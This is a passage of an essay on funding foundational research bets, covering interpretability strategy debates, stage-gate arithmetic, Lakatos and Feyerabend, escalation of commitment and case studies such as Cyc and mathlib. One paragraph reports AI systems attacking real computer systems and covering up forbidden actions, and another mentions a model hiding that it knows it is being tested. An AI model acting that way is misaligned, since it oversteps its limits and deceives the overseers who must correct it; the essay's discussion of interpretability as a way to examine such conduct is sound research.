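| What counts as progress? | Success on a task outside interpretability, compared with simple methods | Explanations that pass increasingly strict tests of whether they account for the model's behaviour |
| What should people study? | Mainly the latest models, which already show worrying behaviour | Small models that people can understand rigorously, as well as other ambitious approaches |
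| What will help with future AI? | Methods that worked on the closest examples available | Knowledge of why a method works |
| What do they expect? | Useful but partial understanding, with much messy detail left over | A fully readable GPT-1 (OpenAI's 2018 model), which would teach researchers how to make a readable GPT-2 |

The two sides disagree less about what should happen than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues want ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, and would welcome a complicated method that was shown to work. But they would judge it by its results on tasks, whereas Gao's strict tests assess the explanation itself. Those tests are much more demanding than reconstruction error, so they are less likely to mislead in the same way. Even so, a perfect explanation of GPT-1 would leave most of the return path untested.

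A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense. An AI system contains far more detail about the world than one person can hold, and answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the system. If Gao would settle for answers that are much more reliable but not certain, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of practical. Another reader thought the ambitious work could still achieve more in the long run, because developers who keep using a practical warning signal may end up with models that no longer trigger it but are just as dangerous. If they understood what made a model dangerous, they could correct that instead.

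Critics of the practical approach also worry about how it chooses problems. One commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Others replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues partly accept the objection, but think researchers are already drawn to basic science more than its value justifies. They also say that a project supervised by Lindsey, which spent a month or two exploring what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, might have failed if it had needed a measurable task from the start. Lindsey's team could work this way partly because it was among the first to study each new Claude model, when much was still undiscovered.

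A year later Anthropic, long the best-known home of ambitious interpretability, had moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and new basic research on how models think. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals less of it. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

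These reasons concern what safety work needs now, so they don't show that full understanding is impossible. But they weaken one argument for practical methods, that reading a model's written reasoning is often enough, as it was with Gemini. If models increasingly leave more of their reasoning unwritten, even researchers who favour practical methods will need better ways to examine the models' internals.

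The evidence so far supports Nanda's criticism of how the field pursued autoencoders. It provides little support for or against Gao's main claim, that deeper understanding will last longer, because nearly every comparison used a tool on the model it was set up for. Researchers could test that claim by choosing one behaviour, such as a model hiding that it knows it is being tested, and building both a simple detector and a detailed explanation of it in one model. They would then use each to make written predictions about the next generation of models, and check them when those models arrive. If Gao is right, the explanation should either keep working or show where it will fail, while the detector may stop working without warning.

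## Can a detour be recognised while it is under way?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after about a year, once the autoencoders had done worse than a simple probe on a practical task. Cyc's builders continued for almost 40 years without publishing a comparable test. Advocates of staged funding think funders should start many enabling bets cheaply and end most of them quickly. Funders would set *stage gates* in advance, each with a date and a test for deciding whether to keep paying.

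Someone who takes this view needs tests that can distinguish good bets from bad ones early, but doesn't have to settle whether foundations or direct work is better in general.

### How good does a test have to be?

Suppose an enabling bet costs 10, pays 40 if it works, and works one time in five. It returns 8 on average, so it loses 2. Now suppose the funder can spend 2 of the 10 on a first stage and then test the result. If the test is perfect, the funder spends the other 8 only when the bet will pay 40. The average gain is then 0.2 × (40 − 8) − 2, or 4.4.

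Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a funder starts 100 such bets, 20 of them good, and uses a test that passes 80% of the good bets and 30% of the bad ones. The first stages cost 200, and finishing the 16 good and 24 bad bets that pass costs another 320. The good ones return 640, so the funder gains 120, or 1.2 per bet started. If the test passes 60% of the bad bets instead, the funder finishes 64 bets at a cost of 512 and loses 0.72 per bet started.

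| Good bets that pass | Bad bets that pass | Average result per bet |
|---|---|---|
| No test | No test | −2 |
| 100% | 0% | +4.4 |
| 80% | 30% | +1.2 |
| 80% | 60% | −0.72 |

With these costs and odds, the average result is 6.4 × (s − f) − 2, where s is the share of good bets that pass and f is the share of bad bets that pass. So the first stage is worthwhile only if good bets pass at least 31 percentage points more often than bad ones.

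The test also has to come early. A perfect test gains only 1.2 if the funder has already spent 6 of the 10, which is no more than the 80%/30% test gains when the funder has spent 2. Once the funder has spent 7.5, even a perfect test gains nothing.

A weak test can also lower the value of a bet that was worth making without one. A bet that works two times in five gains 6 on average with no test. The 80%/60% test lowers that to about 5.4, because it loses more by stopping good bets than it saves by stopping bad ones.

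### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the time limit

Philosophers of science argued about a similar problem around 1970. Imre Lakatos wanted to explain why good scientists often keep a theory after it has made a wrong prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he proposed judging a whole research programme over time. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. When a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, Newton's followers kept the law of gravity and looked for another body that might be pulling on it.

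Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its new versions keep predicting surprising things and some of the predictions come true, as when Halley's comet returned at the time and place Newton's theory implied. He called a programme *degenerating* if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its members only explain the failures afterwards.

Cyc's hard core was the claim that a large store of hand-coded common sense would let a machine learn by reading. Its protective belt included the format of the entries, the number required and the date when the machine would start to learn. Changing the belt isn't a bad sign in itself, and Cyc's move to a richer language was a reasonable repair. But Lenat also raised his estimate of how much knowledge the system would need and postponed the date. Lakatos would have wanted to see a risky new prediction come true along the way.

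Paul Feyerabend objected that no one can use Lakatos's standard to decide when to quit. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he pointed out that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. The standard therefore has practical force only with a time limit. But any limit invites the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", and is open to the same criticism Lakatos had made of other philosophers, that they rejected theories too quickly.

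Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists or funders what to do. In his view, people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that can never arrest anyone, and describes the problem as still open.

The history of astronomy partly supports Feyerabend. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers first detected the shift in 1838, when their instruments were good enough. A stage gate based on that prediction would have stopped Copernican astronomy because of inadequate instruments.

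Lakatos's own method also went wrong in a case he had helped to choose. In 1974 his follower Urbach judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

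A funder can answer Feyerabend's question more easily than a philosopher can. Waiting another year costs money that could go to something else and gives rivals more time to make the tool obsolete. Ending a grant also doesn't mean the idea is dead, since other people can continue it with little money, as small groups did with proof checkers. Feyerabend is still right that any time limit will stop some good programmes. In the arithmetic, these are the 20% of good bets that fail the test, and staged funding is still worthwhile if the test also stops enough bad ones.

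Lakatos also thought that a brilliant group with rich backers might advance almost any programme. A well-funded project may therefore make progress mainly because it is well funded, so the funder should ask what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere.

### Why people carry on

A stage gate is useless if nobody is willing to stop a project that fails. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play executives dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first decision themselves and then learned it had turned out badly. They gave the part they had chosen more money in the next round than other students did. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*, and most early follow-up studies supported Staw's finding.

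Recent replications have been much less clear. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no sign of the effect. Participants instead put more money into more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists that failure and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw.

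So a funder shouldn't assume that everyone who persists with a struggling project does so because of a bias. But a student who spends an hour with imaginary money may not behave like someone who has worked on a project for ten years.

People may also persist with a failing project to keep others' trust. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people placed more trust in decision makers who stuck with a failing course than in those who abandoned it. If colleagues and backers react the same way, a project leader may lose more by stopping than by wasting another year's money.

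Wrongly stopping a project can also affect later decisions. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) report two experiments with innovation managers. Managers who had wrongly dropped a promising project expected to regret dropping the next one, which made those especially keen on gains more likely to keep a failing project. Nickel and colleagues also note that wrongful stops are harder to count than wrongful continuations. A failed project leaves a record of its cost, while a wrongly stopped one may be discovered only if a competitor succeeds with the same idea. Funders who learn from their own records may therefore make their gates too strict.

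One practical remedy is to let someone else decide whether to continue. In a 2024 study that Nickel and colleagues review, people escalated their commitment most when they had set the goal themselves and least when they had inherited it.

### Do stage gates improve results?

DARPA asks people to answer eight questions about a proposed project. George Heilmeier, a former director, wrote them, and DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* gives the full list. In short, they ask:

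- what the project is trying to do, in plain language
- how people do it today, and where that falls short
- what is new, and why it should succeed
- who would benefit, and how much
- what could go wrong
- how much it will cost
- how long it will take
- which "exams" will test for success midway and at the end

Answering the question about current practice requires a baseline, and answering the one about exams requires stage gates. Lenat's 1985 plan for Cyc would have done well on most of the questions but badly on the one about exams, because the builders could always say that Cyc needed more knowledge.

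The questions seem sensible, but nobody appears to have compared projects that had to answer them with similar projects that did not. The best data on gates come from ARPA-E, an energy research agency modelled on DARPA. Its programme directors meet each project team every quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed an important milestone and may not recover.

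The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* analysed 440 completed projects and found that the agency had ended only 25 early. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. A project with a red rating had a 34% chance of a better rating the next quarter. Some projects had several red quarters in a row, then recovered and ran to full term, so a rule of stopping projects after two red quarters would have ended them.

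These figures are evidence against very strict gates, but weaker evidence than they seem. A rating can improve because the team solves its problem or because the director relaxes the milestone, and the data don't distinguish the two. There was also no control group of similar projects without active management. The reviewers did find that a typical project changed director once, with no visible harm, which is encouraging for anyone who wants someone new to judge a project at a gate.

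Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study how the agency changed project budgets and schedules. Staff reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects they cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up about the same size without a cut. Staff may have picked the right projects to cut, or the cuts themselves may have reduced the results. Either way, ARPA-E relies mostly on frequent adjustments by experts rather than on a fixed test on a fixed date. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this style of funding suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies.

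The best-known evidence against short, strict reviews comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compared two kinds of funding in biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds scientists for five years, often renews their funding, tolerates early failure and gives those it drops two more years of support. Ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have narrower aims and end at once if the agency doesn't renew them.

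One study compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. According to MIT News, the HHMI group produced twice as many papers in the top 5% by citations and three times as many in the top 1%. Compared with 92 holders of a more selective NIH grant, the HHMI group produced about the same number in the top 5% and 50% more in the top 1%.

According to the blog Nintil, the effect seems too large to be true, and a scheme for a small elite probably would not work for everyone. HHMI may also have picked people who were about to do well anyway, although the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure. HHMI still reviews its scientists, so the comparison is better evidence for spacing reviews further apart than for removing them. For enabling bets, spacing reviews further apart conflicts with the arithmetic, which favours early tests.

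### Five tests at five dates

The histories of Cyc, the Fifth Generation project, the Protein Data Bank and mathlib suggest five questions that a funder could ask while work is still going on:

- Outside use: do people who didn't build the infrastructure choose to use it?
- Intermediate payoff: has the unfinished version already helped someone with their own work?
- Gain over a baseline: has anyone shown that it beats the simplest rival method?
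- Forecasts kept: have the builders done what they said they would do by now?
- Return path: can they still say how they will use it on the target problem?

The table applies these tests using only what a well-informed funder could have known at the time.

| Test | Cyc, 1990 | Cyc, 1995 | Fifth Generation, early 1987 | Protein Data Bank, early 1994 | mathlib, autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
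| Outside use | No | Very little | Little | Yes | Partly |
| Intermediate payoff | No | Mainly prototypes | Little | Yes | Some |
| Gain over a baseline | Not shown | Not shown | In doubt | Not shown for prediction | No |
| Forecasts kept | Disputed | On size only | Yes | No dated forecast | No dated forecast |
| Return path still stated | Yes | Yes, but later | Yes | Yes, without a date | Yes, without a date |

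A funder who read only Cyc's 1990 midterm report would have passed the project on forecasts, but one who compared the work with the 1985 plan would probably have failed it. This is a good reason for someone other than the builders to judge whether a project passes the test.

By 1995 Cyc had its million entries. Lenat and colleagues had a working prototype that checked staff records for absurdities, such as an employee apparently hired before birth. Another prototype interpreted the column headings in a user's empty table, then searched databases to fill it in. But most of the applications in Lenat's survey were "not yet under way", and learning by reading was still some way off.

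The only test Cyc clearly passed in 1995 was having a return path. Stopping then would have avoided most of the cost, since the team had used about 100 of the 2,000 person-years that Cyc had taken by 2022. (Customers paid for much of the later work, though.)

The Fifth Generation project did best on forecasts, and it would easily have passed a gate review that checked only whether the engineers were meeting their targets. The baseline test would have flagged a problem because of IBM Japan's 1986 compiler results. ICOT had probably spent only about a third of its budget by early 1987, so MITI could still have stopped work on the processors while continuing to fund work on languages.

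The Protein Data Bank was useful to crystallographers by early 1994. But nobody had measured how much its data helped to predict protein shapes, or made a dated forecast that could be checked. A funder who insisted on a measured gain or a forecast that had come true would have closed the archive 26 years before AlphaFold 2.

The baseline test would also have stopped mathlib in the autumn of 2020, because formalising a proof still took far more work than having it refereed. Most of the library's users were the volunteers writing it. Less than two years later, volunteers had used it to check the whole of Scholze's theorem.

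A stated return path does not help tell these cases apart, because the builders had one in every case. Mathlib later mattered more for checking proofs written by AI than for the use its volunteers had in mind.

The outside-use test separates the cases best. The Protein Data Bank clearly passes it, mathlib partly passes, and Cyc and the Fifth Generation project do badly. The intermediate-payoff test gives much the same results, so using both adds less than it seems to. The forecast test is the least useful, because builders can meet every forecast for a machine that nobody turns out to need. Only the Fifth Generation project clearly passes it.

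The pass mark should also depend on the cost of the next stage. In the earlier example, a bet that fails the 80%/30% test still has about a 7% chance of being good. If finishing it costs 8 and success pays 40, the chance has to be at least 20%, so the funder should stop. If finishing costs 1, a 2.5% chance is enough, and the funder should carry on despite the failed test. Mathlib's volunteers could reasonably continue on evidence that should have stopped a ¥54 billion computer project.

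### Hindsight and famous cases

These tests are much easier to apply when one knows how each project ended. Anyone who knows that ICOT's processors had no future will look for the compiler results of 1986 and give them a lot of weight. A funder in 1986 would have seen many other results, some of which supported the opposite conclusion.

The result also depends on the date chosen. By the autumn of 2022, mathlib would have done much better on outside use and intermediate payoff. The Protein Data Bank might have failed on outside use in the mid-1970s, when its head was still writing to crystallographers to tell them it existed.

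People sometimes know beforehand that a goal is worth reaching. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives the example of blue light from semiconductors. Researchers in the early 1990s knew that an efficient source would be transformational, and gallium nitride turned out to provide one, though the full effect on lighting took decades to become visible. A funder who knew that the goal was valuable would still not have known which material to back.

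A bigger problem is that people write histories mainly of great successes and expensive failures. If 16 of the 20 good bets in the earlier example of 100 had early outside users, historians would notice and recommend outside use as a test. But whether the test is useful also depends on the 80 bad bets. If 24 of them had early outside users, a funder who relied on the test would gain 1.2 per bet. If 48 did, the funder would lose 0.72 per bet. Hardly anyone writes about a failed dataset that had a few hundred satisfied users in its second year, so we can't learn from the histories which figure is closer.

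The five decisions in the table have the same weakness. They come from four well-known projects, and two of the decisions concern Cyc.

Funders could collect better evidence by scoring all their current bets on the five tests and comparing the scores with the outcomes ten years later. They would also have to let some projects that fail the tests continue, to learn how many good projects they would reject by relying on the tests. Choosing these projects at random would make the comparison fair.

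With the 80%/30% test, 60 of the 100 bets fail, and four of those are good. Continuing one failed bet in ten would cost 48 and return 16 on average, a net loss of 32, or about a quarter of the 120 that the test had gained. Those six bets would most likely include no good one, so a single funder would learn very little, and many funders would have to pool their results for years.
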